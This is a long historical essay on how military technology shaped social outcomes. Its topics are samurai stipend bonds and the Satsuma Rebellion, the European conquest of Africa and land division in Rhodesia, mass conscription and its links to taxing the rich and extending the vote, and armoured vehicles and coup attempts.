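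The rebels had rifles and artillery but no way to replace what they used, and by the summer they were casting bullets from whatever metal they could find. Perhaps 30,000 men fought for Saigo over the eight months. The government sent about 60,000, moving them by steamship and directing them by telegraph. For close fighting it also relied on police units of former samurai, including men from Aizu, a domain that Satsuma had helped defeat in 1868. On 24 September Saigo died with his last few hundred followers on a hill above Kagoshima. More than 6,000 men had died on each side.

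The war cost the government about 42 million yen, roughly four-fifths of a year's revenue. It borrowed 15 million from the Fifteenth National Bank, which former lords and court nobles had founded with their commutation bonds, and printed most of the rest. The bank paid its shareholders 10 to 12 per cent a year, according to Nakamura, so former lords, whose ancestors had relied on the samurai, profited from a loan used to defeat samurai rebels.

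### What happened to the bonds

The extra paper money helped double the price of rice between 1877 and 1880, so a fixed income of 29 yen bought about half as much rice as before. Until 1875 the samurai had received rice, so rising prices would not have hurt them in this way. Farmers gained from the inflation because their tax was also fixed in yen while their crops sold for more.

The government did not deliver the conversion bonds until June 1878, when prices were already rising. It had changed the banking law so that holders could use their bonds to found banks, but fewer than a tenth of former samurai became bank shareholders. Records covering 31 per cent of the bonds by value show that in 1882 and 1883 samurai still owned only 17.8 per cent of them, and 6.7 per cent in the Osaka area. Many who still had bonds had mortgaged them.

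Nakamura argues that the government in effect cancelled more than 60 per cent of the stipends without compensation. This probably overstates what the bonds alone did, because his total includes the earlier cuts by the domains. Unlike most stipends, a bond could be sold. This helped a man who wanted to open a shop or pay a debt, but it also meant that a family could lose its whole hereditary income in one bad year.

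### Why most samurai accepted the bonds

Compensation explains the lords' behaviour better than the samurai's. The lords received enough to live well, and a domain might have united around them. The 7 per cent bonds may have seemed acceptable in 1876, before inflation, because their interest nearly matched the old stipends. But the samurai had accepted much larger cuts between 1868 and 1871 with no compensation, and Kagoshima rebelled after receiving the best terms.

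Jobs in the government gave some samurai a reason to support it. Former samurai held most of the senior posts in the ministries and the army, and many others became policemen, teachers and local officials. Okubo Toshimichi, the minister who directed the war against Saigo, had been Saigo's boyhood friend in Kagoshima, and Saigo's younger brother ran the army ministry in Tokyo during the fighting. Nakamura stresses that only a small share of samurai found such work, so it cannot have satisfied the class as a whole. It may still have mattered a great deal, because many of the people who took these posts could have led a revolt.

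Fear of foreign powers persuaded many leaders that Japan needed a single army and treasury. The British navy had bombarded Kagoshima in 1863, and a Western fleet had destroyed Choshu's coastal guns in 1864. There is less evidence that this fear reconciled poor samurai to losing their incomes, and some saw the foreign threat as a reason to keep the samurai. Saigo had wanted a confrontation with Korea partly because a war would have given the samurai something to do.

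Division among the domains seems more important. Samurai had served some 260 separate lords, and many had fought one another as recently as 1869. The rebels of 1874 and 1876 rose one domain at a time, so the government could send men from elsewhere against them. The government's gradual approach also helped, as Powell's rule about the speed of decline would predict.

The samurai's dependence on stipends made all of this easier. By the time the bonds arrived, most samurai lived in former castle towns, without farms or a lord to lead them, and they would have had to fight the government that paid them. Kagoshima was the exception in almost every respect, with samurai in the villages, a sympathetic local government and its own arsenals. Its revolt fits the view that organisation and supplies mattered more than the strength of the samurai's grievances, but one case cannot settle the question,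 particularly as Saigo's fame brought in men whom nobody else could have recruited.

After 1877 no large group of samurai took up arms again. In May 1878 six of them murdered Okubo in Tokyo. Many more samurai joined a campaign for an elected assembly, and the government promised one in 1881. It gave the former lords titles of nobility in 1884 and seats in the upper house when the parliament opened in 1890.

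## Machine guns and the seizure of African land, 1880 to 1930

Japan's government defeated Saigo's rebels in 1877 with rifles and steamers that Japanese rulers had begun buying from Europe and America barely twenty years earlier. Few African rulers had the same chance to rearm. In 1880 Europeans controlled Algeria, the far south, and ports and small colonies along the coasts. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent. The conquerors used much the same weapons everywhere but treated the land very differently. In Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the law eventually reserved half the country for white owners, while in Nigeria African farmers kept most of their land and paid taxes.

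### How Europe got so far ahead

In 1800 an infantryman loaded his musket from the muzzle, usually standing up, and could fire two or three times a minute. By the 1870s European soldiers had breech-loading rifles, which took a metal cartridge at the rear of the barrel, so a man could reload lying down. Magazine rifles, which held several cartridges, followed in the 1880s. In 1884 the American inventor Hiram Maxim demonstrated a gun that used its own recoil to eject the spent cartridge, load another and fire it. It could fire about 600 rounds a minute, as long as its crew had ammunition and water to cool the barrel.

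Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, estimates how much weapons improved. He puts the useful range of an infantry weapon at 120 yards in 1800 and 600 yards in 1911. On an index of how many men a weapon could kill in ideal conditions, an infantryman's power grew by 1.6 per cent a year between 1750 and 1903, or about elevenfold in total. A field gunner's power grew by 4.4 to 5.1 per cent a year from 1765 to 1898, or roughly 300 to 750 times in total. Conditions in battle were never ideal, and Hoffman notes that even the best field gun of the 1890s could do little against men in trenches.

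Industry explains much of Europe's expansion, but Europeans already controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, counting Europe itself and former colonies, when factories had hardly spread beyond Britain. Disease is another common explanation, but it applies mainly to the Americas, where smallpox and measles helped Europeans. The peoples of Asia had the same resistance as the invaders, and in tropical Africa Europeans were the ones more likely to die of disease.

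Hoffman argues that western Europe's rulers were competing in a kind of tournament. They fought one another constantly for glory, territory and trade, and spent heavily on guns, warships and fortresses because the winner took the prize. They learned from each war which weapons and methods worked, and copied whatever had beaten them. Elsewhere at least one of these conditions was missing. China was usually so much larger than its neighbours that it had no real rival, and its main enemies were nomads, against whom early guns were of limited use. The Ottomans and Russians had to divide their money between gunpowder weapons and cavalry. The Indian state of Mysore nearly defeated the British East India Company, but Hoffman thinks it lacked the time to build an efficient tax system. After 1815 the European powers seldom fought in Europe, but they kept paying for military research because they still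 feared one another.

They also let private adventurers make war abroad. China and Japan restricted foreign trade and gun ownership, and Islamic law made it hard for Ottoman merchants to form companies that outlived their partners. A European company, by contrast, could keep raising money for forts and soldiers for decades.

Hoffman's theory is more convincing on why Europeans had better weapons than on when they used them in Africa. Europeans traded on the African coast for almost four centuries without taking much of the interior, largely because malaria killed so many of them. Quinine and river steamers, which Hoffman also discusses, may have mattered as much to the timing of conquest as rifles did.

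### The agreement to stop selling rifles

African rulers had bought muskets from European traders for generations. As European armies replaced their first breech-loaders in the 1880s, the old ones became cheap, and traders began to sell those as well. In July 1890 seventeen governments signed an agreement in Brussels meant to stop these sales.

The official American text, *General Act—Slave Trade*, covers all of Africa between 20 degrees north and 22 degrees south. Importers had to deposit firearms in a public warehouse, and officials could not release rifles, magazine guns or breech-loaders. Traders could sell only smoothbore flintlock muskets and ordinary gunpowder, and could sell neither where the slave trade continued. Governments exempted their own forces and could license individuals who guaranteed not to pass a weapon on, as well as travellers who needed one for self-defence. The rules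 were to last for twelve years, then renew every two years unless a signatory objected.

The governments justified the ban by citing the role of guns in slave raids and in wars between African peoples, and both claims had some truth. Brahm (2021), in *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa*, traces the ban's origins to events in East Africa and a naval blockade there, and argues that it also served the shared interests of the empires then dividing the continent. The text of the ban supports this argument, since a government trying only to stop slave raids would have had less reason to deny rifles to the raiders' victims.

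Smuggling continued, and many modern rifles were already in Africa, so the ban cannot have created the difference in firepower. It did make it harder for African rulers to catch up by buying weapons, as the Japanese domains had done in the 1860s.

### Farms for volunteers

The Ndebele kingdom, in what is now south-western Zimbabwe, had acquired modern rifles just before the ban. Its king, Lobengula, commanded regiments of young men, owned or controlled most of the cattle, and took tribute from some of the neighbouring Shona. In 1888 Charles Rudd, an agent of the diamond magnate Cecil Rhodes, persuaded Lobengula to grant exclusive rights to the kingdom's minerals. According to a British parliamentary speech recorded in Hansard, the price was £100 a month, 1,000 guns and a steamboat. The guns were breech-loading Martini-Henry rifles with about 100 cartridges each, hardly enough for both training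 and a war.

Rhodes used the concession to obtain a royal charter for his British South Africa Company, which allowed it to govern as well as to mine. In 1890 the company sent a column of armed pioneers into Shona country, promising each a farm and fifteen gold claims. Most of them sold their farms for £100 to a single firm and went prospecting, as ZimFieldGuide's *Re-examining the events leading up to the ‘Victoria incident’* recounts. They found little gold. The company soon ran so short of money that it cut its police from about 650 men to about 40.

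In July 1893 Lobengula sent a force to punish Shona communities near the settlement of Fort Victoria, and it killed Shona who worked for the settlers. Leander Starr Jameson, who ran the territory for the company, decided to attack Lobengula's kingdom. He had almost no soldiers and little cash, so in August he signed the Victoria Agreement with settlers who volunteered to fight. Each man could mark out a farm of 3,000 morgen, about 6,300 acres, anywhere in Lobengula's country without having to live on it, along with fifteen claims on gold reefs and five on river gravel. The company would take half of the loot, mostly cattle, and the officers and men would share the rest equally.

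Like the Roman triumvirs who promised their legions the land of eighteen cities, Jameson promised his soldiers land that he did not yet control. In 1919 a member of parliament asked when the government had learned of a secret agreement to give away more than 4 million acres (Hansard, 1919). That would make about 630 farms, which fits the size of the volunteer force. Hansard had already reported a question in November 1893 about a London syndicate that had provisionally arranged to buy the rights to some 20,000 acres from men who were still fighting.

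### The Shangani and the Bembesi

About 670 white volunteers invaded in October, with several hundred African auxiliaries, five Maxim guns, two light field guns and a few other quick-firing weapons. At night they drew their wagons into a defensive ring. Several thousand Ndebele attacked the camp on the Shangani river before dawn on 25 October, and the machine guns stopped them well short of the wagons. On 1 November, near the Bembesi river, two of Lobengula's best regiments, about 1,700 men, charged across open ground in daylight while most of the army stayed behind them. Only a handful of the white volunteers died in the two battles, though their auxiliaries, who camped outside the wagons, seem to have suffered more. Nobody made a reliable count of the Ndebele dead, and European estimates run from about 500 to 1,500 on the Shangani and from about 500 to over 1,000 on the Bembesi.

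Many Ndebele had Martini-Henrys, but they fired high and used the rifles to support the massed attacks they had practised with spears. These differences in training and tactics count as military technology under Hoffman's broad definition, which also includes supply. The Ndebele were also at much less of a disadvantage away from the Maxims. In December a patrol under Major Allan Wilson crossed the Shangani in pursuit of the king, and the river rose behind it, cutting it off from the machine guns. The Ndebele surrounded the patrol and killed Wilson and the 33 men still with him.

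Wilson's defeat made no difference to the war. Lobengula had already burned his capital, Bulawayo, and Khama, a Tswana king who had feared Ndebele raids for decades, had sent well over a thousand men to support a second column from the south. Lobengula died early in 1894 without making peace. His death left the Ndebele with nobody who could bargain for the whole kingdom, and the company behaved as if it owed them nothing.

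### Two reserves and a rising

The company treated most Ndebele cattle as Lobengula's property, and therefore as loot. Hansard for December 1893 records questions in parliament about who would own the captured herds, and about a report that Jameson had marked out a township with a radius of four miles around Bulawayo. When the company divided the remaining cattle in 1895, it left the Ndebele about 41,000 head by its own count. They had probably owned more than 200,000 before the war.

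A land commission met in 1894, after the volunteers had claimed most of the good land around Bulawayo. It assigned the Ndebele two reserves, Gwaai and Shangani, totaling about 6,500 square miles. This was roughly 4 million acres, about as much as Jameson had promised his volunteers. Much of it was dry and remote, and few Ndebele moved there. Most stayed where they were as tenants of white owners, who often lived elsewhere. As in 1890, many volunteers had sold their rights, and large companies accumulated the farms.

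In December 1895 Jameson led most of the company's police on a raid into the Transvaal, a neighbouring Boer republic, where the Boers captured them. The Ndebele rose in March 1896 and killed more than 140 settlers within weeks. The Ndebele had lost their cattle and land, and the company's officials had been forcing young men to work for settlers. Rinderpest, a cattle plague, had also just arrived, and the government was shooting healthy animals to stop it spreading.

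This time the Ndebele avoided massed charges. When British troops arrived, they withdrew to the Matopo Hills, where boulders and caves gave them cover from the Maxims. Like a medieval castle, the hills made an attack too expensive. The company was paying for the war, and that August Rhodes went into the hills to negotiate. The Ndebele leaders obtained salaried posts, and their people could return to their old land and stay there undisturbed for two years. The Shona, who had risen in June without a unified leadership, got no such settlement, and the company's forces hunted them down over the following year.

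The Ndebele handed over guns as part of the peace, and when the two years ended, landowners demanded rent and labour from them. The English rebels of 1381 had also found that promises made to them while they were armed did not last.

### Who owned the country

After the risings, a British government order of 1898 required the company to assign Africans enough land to live on, and the land had to be suitable for their farming and herding (Article 81, quoted in Colonial Office 1914). Africans could also buy land on the same terms as anyone else, but few had the money.

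The order did not settle who owned the unsold land. By 1918 four parties claimed about 50 million acres of it. The newspaper column *An Empire Lawsuit* lists them as the company, the elected members of the settlers' legislature, the Crown, and a British humanitarian society arguing on behalf of the Africans. Rhodes had always believed that the company got the land from Lobengula. The company's lawyers could also argue that the Crown had left the disposal of all land to the company when it gave the company power to grant land and a duty to create reserves, an argument anticipated in a Colonial Office letter in the Public Record Office. Meanwhile the company kept selling land, and in Hansard (1917) the colonial secretary saw no reason to doubt its right to do so, as long as it respected Article 81.

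The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the highest court for the colonies, decided the case in July 1918. Its judgment, *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919), holds that when a chartered company conquers territory, it does so on behalf of the Crown, which can become the owner without formal annexation. The judges rejected the African claim because, in their view, any earlier rights had given way to the white settlement that the Crown had approved. The Spectator (1918) explained that the company could still, while it governed the territory, use land sales to repay itself for the money it had spent on administration. Its shareholders needed the money, since the company paid no dividend in all its years of rule.

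In 1922 Southern Rhodesia's settlers voted for self-government over joining South Africa, and control of the unsold land passed to their new government in 1923. Two years later a commission found that Africans had bought only fourteen farms, totalling fewer than 50,000 acres, but white farmers still feared that Africans would buy more. The Land Apportionment Act of 1930 ended Africans' right to buy land wherever they chose. It set aside about 49.1 million acres for Europeans, 21.1 million for African reserves and 7.5 million where individual Africans could buy farms, and left 17.8 million unassigned. The country had about 50,000 white inhabitants and over a million Africans, so the Act allowed almost 1,000 acres for each white person and about 26 for each African.

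This division came in 1930, 37 years after the battle of the Bembesi, and governments enforced it slowly, moving many African tenants off white farms only in later decades. The defeat of 1893 had removed the Ndebele's means of resisting, but no battle required the division, and its terms reflected the settlers' control of parliament.

### The Basotho keep their guns

The Basotho live in the mountains of Lesotho. In the 1860s the Boers of the Orange Free State took much of their best farmland, and in 1868 the Basotho king, Moshoeshoe, persuaded Britain to annex what remained. Three years later Britain handed the territory to the Cape Colony, whose government worried about the guns that Basotho men were buying with wages from the Kimberley diamond mines.

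In 1880 the Cape ordered the Basotho to surrender their firearms. Many refused, fearing that the colony would take their land next. They fought on horseback in country they knew, and that October they caught a mounted force at Qalabani and killed 39 men. The Cape spent more than £3 million without subduing them. In 1881 the British high commissioner proposed a compromise that would let the Basotho keep their guns if they registered them and paid for a licence, but many ignored it. Britain took direct control of the territory in 1884.

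The Basotho paid hut tax to the British, but white settlers could not buy land in Basutoland. This was partly because the Basotho were armed, but they had also fought in 1880, before the Maxim existed, against a small colony that was paying for the war itself. Their land was steep and had no known gold. British rule also protected them from the Boers, so both sides had reasons to reach an agreement.

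### Ethiopia's rifles

Menelik II, who became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889, imported weapons on a much larger scale. He bought them from French, Russian and even Italian suppliers, and paid largely with taxes and exports such as ivory and coffee. Italy, which claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate, had put Ethiopia forward as a party to the Brussels agreement, which helped Menelik argue that he could import arms legally.

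Menelik rejected the Italian protectorate over Ethiopia, and Italy invaded. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, about 17,700 Italian and Eritrean soldiers with 56 artillery pieces faced an Ethiopian army of around 100,000, most of whom had rifles. The Italian commander advanced at night in separate columns, which lost touch with one another, and the Ethiopians destroyed them one by one. About 6,000 men died on the Italian side, and probably a similar number on the other. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October but kept Eritrea. Menelik was lucky that the Italians attacked when they did, because his army was running out of food and might have had to leave within days.

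Victory protected Ethiopia's ruling class better than it protected some of its farmers. Menelik had already used imported rifles to conquer peoples to the south. He stationed soldiers there, known as *neftenya* from an Amharic word for a gun, and gave them rights to the labour and produce of local households. Non-European rulers could evidently also use superior firepower to support their soldiers from other people's land.

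### Why some farmers lost their land and others paid tax

Colonial governments depended heavily on African soldiers, and some African allies gained land in return. In the 1890s the kingdom of Buganda helped Britain to conquer the peoples around it. Under an agreement of 1900, Buganda's chiefs and other notables received about 8,000 square miles as private estates, while ordinary people paid hut tax. An ally's reward depended on what it could still do for the British. The Shona who helped the British fight the Ndebele in 1893 had no comparable force, and most Shona lost land along with the Ndebele.

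The cattle disease rinderpest does not explain why the Ndebele were conquered or why Menelik won at Adwa. It reached the Ndebele only after their conquest in 1893, though it then made recovery much harder. Menelik won even though rinderpest had killed most of Ethiopia's cattle and caused a severe famine in the years before the battle.

A railway could lead a colonial government to bring in white settlers or to rely on African farmers. The line from the coast to Lake Victoria, which Britain completed in 1901, had cost over £5 million and had little to carry, so officials invited white settlers to farm the Kenyan highlands. In northern Nigeria, African farmers planted far more groundnuts for export after the railway reached Kano in about 1911, and the government collected its revenue without bringing in settlers.

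Company finance is a stronger explanation in Rhodesia, because Jameson could not have raised his force in 1893 without offering land. This explanation does not hold everywhere. Kenya's settlers got their land from the British government. The Royal Niger Company, which ruled much of what became Nigeria, also had a charter and machine guns, but it made its money by trading in palm oil and other produce, so it needed Africans to keep farming.

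The value of what farmers already produced seems to explain much of the difference. If the people of a district pay 20 a year in taxes and export duties, a government that evicts them gives up the 20 and has to pay for the eviction. It gains only if the new owners bring in more. In Nigeria they probably would not have. The soap manufacturer William Lever repeatedly asked for land there for palm plantations, but officials refused, partly because African growers already supplied the oil. The Belgian government, which hoped he would create an export trade in the Congo, gave him a huge concession there in 1911.

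This reasoning does not fully explain Rhodesia, where Africans were selling grain to the mines in the early twentieth century and could have been taxed on a growing income. White farmers wanted less competition and cheaper labour, and once they could elect the government, it considered more than its revenue. Climate also mattered, because Europeans could live in relative safety in the highlands of Rhodesia and Kenya, while malaria kept most of them from settling in West Africa.

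The courts drew a similar distinction. In *Amodu Tijani v The Secretary, Southern Provinces* (1921), the Privy Council ruled that the government of Southern Nigeria owed a Lagos chief, on behalf of his community, the full value of land it had taken. Three years earlier, the same court had found that the Ndebele and Shona had no surviving claim to land in Southern Rhodesia, where white owners already held millions of acres.

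## The mass conscript army and its decline

European governments conquered most of Africa with forces of a few thousand men at a time, many of them Africans, but called up millions when they went to war with one another in 1914. Within a few years, several of them had given poorer men the vote and raised taxes on the rich to levels that few politicians would have proposed in 1913. Many scholars interpret these changes as a bargain in which rulers granted political rights and taxed the rich more heavily in return for mass service. But conscripts were not an armed elite. The state owned their rifles and could replace them, so it is not obvious why it had to give them anything in return.

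### Why armies grew and then shrank

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2014) tests how far technology explains the size of armies in thirteen countries between 1600 and 2000, covering each country only for the years when it was a great power. It measures mobilisation as the number of troops a government kept for use against foreign enemies, excluding reserves, colonial troops and police, divided by the country's population. A working paper with the same title (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012) gives average mobilisation for years of war.

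| Century | Average army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew in every century, but until the twentieth they took about the same share of the population. The two world wars account for most of the later rise.

Before railways, food supply limited the size of armies. Wagons could not bring enough food from home, so soldiers took it from the country they crossed. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains could carry far more men, food and shells, and the telegraph let generals direct forces too large to control with messengers on horseback. France first used railways on a large scale in war during its 1859 campaign in Italy.

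Onorato and colleagues compared the same countries' wartime armies before and after 1789, 1859 and 1970. They found no significant change after 1789, the year of the French Revolution. After 1859, armies were on average 2 million men larger and mobilisation was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical weapons, armies were 1.2 million men smaller and mobilisation was 2 percentage points lower. When the researchers controlled for the length of each country's railways, the estimated increase after 1859 fell to about 220,000 men and was not statistically significant. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers.

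Railways explain the share of the population under arms less well. Accounting for railway track reduced the estimated jump in mobilisation after 1859 only from 2.1 to 1.2 points, and the jump remained statistically significant. Something else was also drawing people into armies, perhaps better farming, which needed fewer workers, or governments that kept better records of their citizens.

Governments that expected a war might also have built more railways, in which case the railways would be a sign of military ambition and not a cause of large armies. In response, Onorato and colleagues cite the economist Dan Bogart, who found that threatened governments tended to take over existing railways but not to build more. They also compare Britain's army and navy, since trains were much more useful to soldiers than to sailors. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by about 150 per cent and the army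 by 1,231 per cent. They admit that any other invention that mattered more on land than at sea could have produced the same difference.

Figures for the French army contradict the view of many political scientists that the mass army dates from 1793, when the revolutionary government declared a *levée en masse*, a call on the whole nation to defend France. By 1794 France had about 732,000 soldiers, twice its previous peak in 1747. But the population had also grown, so the share of people in the army had risen by about 60 per cent, to 2.7 per cent, and it fell to 1.7 per cent the following year. Napoleon reached 2.7 per cent again in 1812. He let rich conscripts hire substitutes, which France allowed until 1872. The French army of 1918 was more than six times as large as Napoleon's.

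A doubling is still a big change for France, so the finding fits the great powers as a group better than it fits France alone. Patriotism may also have mattered later. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough measure of national feeling, because schools taught patriotism, and found that higher literacy went with larger armies only in countries with extensive railways. Men may have been willing to fight for the nation well before states could feed armies that large.

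Governments conscripted these men because hiring them would have cost too much. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick pointed out in the nineteenth century that the taxes needed to pay millions of soldiers an ordinary wage would greatly damage the economy. Many states had long conscripted some of their poorer subjects, but universal conscription spread with the railways. Onorato and colleagues define it as a system that neither exempts property owners nor lets men buy a substitute. Austria adopted it in 1868 and Russia in 1874. Onorato and colleagues date Japan's to 1873, although men there could still pay to escape service. Prussia had adopted it in 1813, before it had any railways.

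The evidence on why armies shrank is weaker. A government that can hit a distant target accurately has less need to send soldiers to it, and from the late 1970s Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army across Europe. The share of the population mobilised was at least 1.3 percentage points lower in countries with cruise missiles. But this link disappears when the researchers leave out the two world wars, and they found no significant link between cruise missiles and the end of conscription. The results for nuclear weapons are similar. Great powers with nuclear weapons may have kept smaller armies because they expected not to fight one another.

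Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have fought a long war with accurate missiles and drones, yet both have called up hundreds of thousands of men. Lithuania and Sweden brought back conscription after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Precision weapons seem to reduce the need for soldiers mainly when the enemy can neither respond with the same weapons nor hold a long front.

### Taxes on the rich

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that inequality depends on the share of the population that a state uses for war, which he called the military participation ratio. He reasoned that when the ratio is high, rulers depend on many people and have to treat them better, whereas a few specialist fighters can take what they like from everyone else. He added that the effect also depends on how tightly the state controls its soldiers, so his theory allowed for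 mass armies under despots.

In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) tested part of this idea using the top income tax rates of 20 countries between 1800 and 2013. Mass mobilisation for war was associated with a rise of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate. They found no evidence that giving all men the vote had raised rates. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their 2016 book, reports their comparison for the First World War. The average top rate rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920 in countries that mobilised, and from 10 to 17 per cent in those that did not.

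Taxes on the poor rose as well, but by much less. In Britain a person with £100 a year paid 5.4 per cent in tax in 1913 and 9.9 per cent in 1918. For someone with £10,000 the share rose from 8 to 42.5 per cent. The need for money does not fully explain the larger increase for the rich, because the governments in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most.

Scheve and Stasavage think ideas of fairness explain why mass conscription led to higher taxes on the rich. If the state makes poor men risk their lives while rich men stay at home and profit from war contracts, taxing the rich more can partly compensate for the unequal sacrifice. Canada is their clearest example. In April 1917 its finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, labour groups demanded the "conscription of wealth", and in July the government introduced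 an income tax bill. In the British parliament, arguments of this kind made up less than 6 per cent of claims about fair taxation before the war and 62 per cent during it.

Hemel objects that this reasoning would justify taxing everyone who stayed at home, not only the rich. He suspects that bargaining power mattered more than the arguments. Governments suddenly needed young men, most of whom were poor or middle class, while the rich held most of the capital. Politicians may then have presented higher taxes on the rich as a matter of fairness.

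Hemel's account leaves out that a conscript who refuses to serve goes to prison, while a hired soldier can refuse a low wage. In the bargaining model, a group that cannot withhold its service gets little for it. Conscripts therefore had to bargain collectively, often through others, such as unions that could stop the munitions factories or voters who could remove the government. They could also mutiny, as many French soldiers did in 1917.

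This would explain why elections seem to matter. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's two calculations, mass war raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by 1 point elsewhere. In the other, the gap was much smaller and could be due to chance. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where they lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

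### Three extensions of the vote

Britain is the best-known case of a state granting the vote in return for military service. Before the First World War about six in ten men could vote, and a soldier could lose his place on the register by being away from home. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to all men at 21, and at 19 to those who had served in the war. It took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. These rules strongly suggest that Parliament was rewarding service.

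Some parts of Britain's Representation of the People Act 1918 do not fit the idea that people gained the vote in return for war service. The Act gave the vote to poor men in Ireland, where the government never enforced conscription. It also gave the vote to women, but only those over 30 who met a small property qualification, which excluded most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories. The government had already proposed a wider male franchise in 1912 and dropped it the next year after a dispute over votes for women. The war probably brought forward a reform that would have come within some years anyway, and made it harder to oppose.

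Prussia, the largest state in Germany, conscripted its men for a century without giving them equal votes. All German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but Prussia had divided the voters for its own parliament into three classes since 1849, according to the tax they paid. In 1908 the richest 4 per cent had as much voting power as the poorest 82 per cent. In 1917, with millions of Prussians at the front, the Kaiser promised equal votes. Conservatives in the Prussian parliament blocked the reform in the spring of 1918 and gave way only that autumn, when Germany was losing the war. The system ended with the revolution in November.

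Sweden stayed out of the First World War. It introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners for the vote took up the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". A reform that parliament completed in 1909 gave most men the vote for the lower house, but not those who had failed to do their military service. Rich people still had extra votes in the local elections that decided who sat in the upper house. Conservatives gave up that advantage in December 1918, a month after the revolution in Germany, while crowds were demonstrating in Sweden too. Women voted in a national election for the first time in 1921.

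### Votes without war, and war without votes

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson attributed these reforms to fear of revolution. Their argument depends on the commitment problem. Suppose that workers could gain 40 from a revolution this year, because the government is weak, but will have no such chance next year. The rich offer to pay them 10 a year for ten years. The workers expect the payments to stop once the danger passes, so the offer is worth only 10 to them and they revolt. If they get the vote instead, they can tax the rich to keep the payments going, and peace is worth close to 100 to them.

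Fear of revolution fits Prussia and the second Swedish reform better than gratitude to soldiers does. It also fits Finland, where men and women won equal votes in 1906 after a general strike. Finland was then part of the Russian Empire, which had recently stopped conscripting Finns. But war and revolution are hard to separate, because the crowds that threatened governments in 1918 included many soldiers, and defeat had weakened those governments.

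Neither theory explains every reform. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and Australia did so for national elections in 1902. Neither country had a mass army or faced a serious threat of revolution. In Switzerland, where men had to serve in the army, opponents of women's suffrage argued that only those who defended the country should vote, and women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

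Dictatorships have conscripted millions of people without giving them a say in government. More than 30 million people served in the Soviet forces during the Second World War, but Soviet voters still had no choice of party afterwards. In 1912 Italy let illiterate men vote at 21 if they had done military service and at 30 if they had not. By the end of the 1920s Mussolini had abolished competitive elections but kept conscription. Service did not guarantee rights even in a democracy. The United States drafted Black men from all over the country in both world wars, but southern states kept most Black men there from voting until the 1960s.

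Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in war than other great powers. This could mean that mass armies led to wider voting rights, or equally that people who already had the vote were more willing to serve.

### After the drafts ended

If governments taxed the rich because they needed soldiers, taxes on the rich should have fallen when governments needed fewer soldiers. The United States seems to fit this pattern only in part. The top income tax rate fell from 70 per cent in 1973, when the draft ended, to 28 per cent by 1988. But the rate had been above 90 per cent for a decade after the Korean War, and Hemel points out that it fell to 70 per cent just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam.

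Other countries fit this pattern less well. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, but its top rate on earnings was still 83 per cent in 1979, when Margaret Thatcher's government cut it to 60. Sweden made a large cut to its top rate in 1991 and Germany made several between 1990 and 2005, while both were still conscripting young men. Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), found that the tax increases from mass wars did not disappear when the wars ended.

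This need not contradict Scheve and Stasavage's theory, which concerns sacrifice in war and not peacetime service. They think that high taxes lost their justification as the memory of the wars faded. They doubt that warnings about harm to growth can alone explain the tax cuts of the 1980s, because politicians had been making them since the nineteenth century. They also reject capital mobility as an explanation, because countries that let capital move freely did not have lower top income tax rates. Their argument about growth is less convincing, since voters may have believed an old warning more readily after the inflation and slow growth of the 1970s. Inflation had also pushed many people with ordinary incomes into higher tax brackets, giving them their own reason to want cuts.

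Political rights did not decline along with conscription. Britain lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, nine years after the last call-up. France, Spain, Italy and Germany ended or suspended conscription between 2001 and 2011 without taking the vote from anyone. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict this, since people with votes can use them to defend their rights. Governments also still needed taxes and work from people they no longer needed as soldiers. Elections became less free in Hungary after it ended conscription in 2004, but the same happened in Russia and Turkey, which kept it.

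### Tanks, coups and insurgents

Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) found in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* that coup attempts were less likely in countries whose armies had more machines relative to soldiers, even though a few officers with tanks can surround a palace. They measured mechanisation as the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers and compared it with coup attempts around the world from 1979 to 2019. In their data, 155 of 6,153 country-years had at least one attempt, or about 2.5 per cent.

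For an army with no armoured vehicles, the estimated chance of a coup attempt was 3.5 per cent a year. For an army with about three vehicles per 100 soldiers, it was 1.8 per cent. Three-quarters of the armies had fewer vehicles than that. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attempt would be 30 per cent for the first army and 17 per cent for the second. At the highest level of mechanisation, the yearly chance fell to about 0.6 per cent. Once a coup had begun, mechanisation made no difference to whether it succeeded.

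Choulis and colleagues explain this by the harm that fighting among soldiers would do. Plotters have to work in secret, so they cannot be sure which units will join them. If the other units also have tanks, a wrong guess may start a battle in the capital. Tanks are also easy to see and usually have to come in from bases outside the city. Crowds can block them, as they did in Turkey in 2016. The plotters of Chile's 1973 coup used tanks successfully, but they faced little armed resistance.

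The results hold when Choulis and colleagues control for national income, military spending and the number of soldiers. But mechanisation changes slowly, so most of the evidence comes from differences between countries rather than changes within them. A government that fears its officers may also refuse to buy them tanks. The researchers tried to correct for this, and the link remained. Including mechanisation only slightly improved their predictions of coups in data they had set aside.

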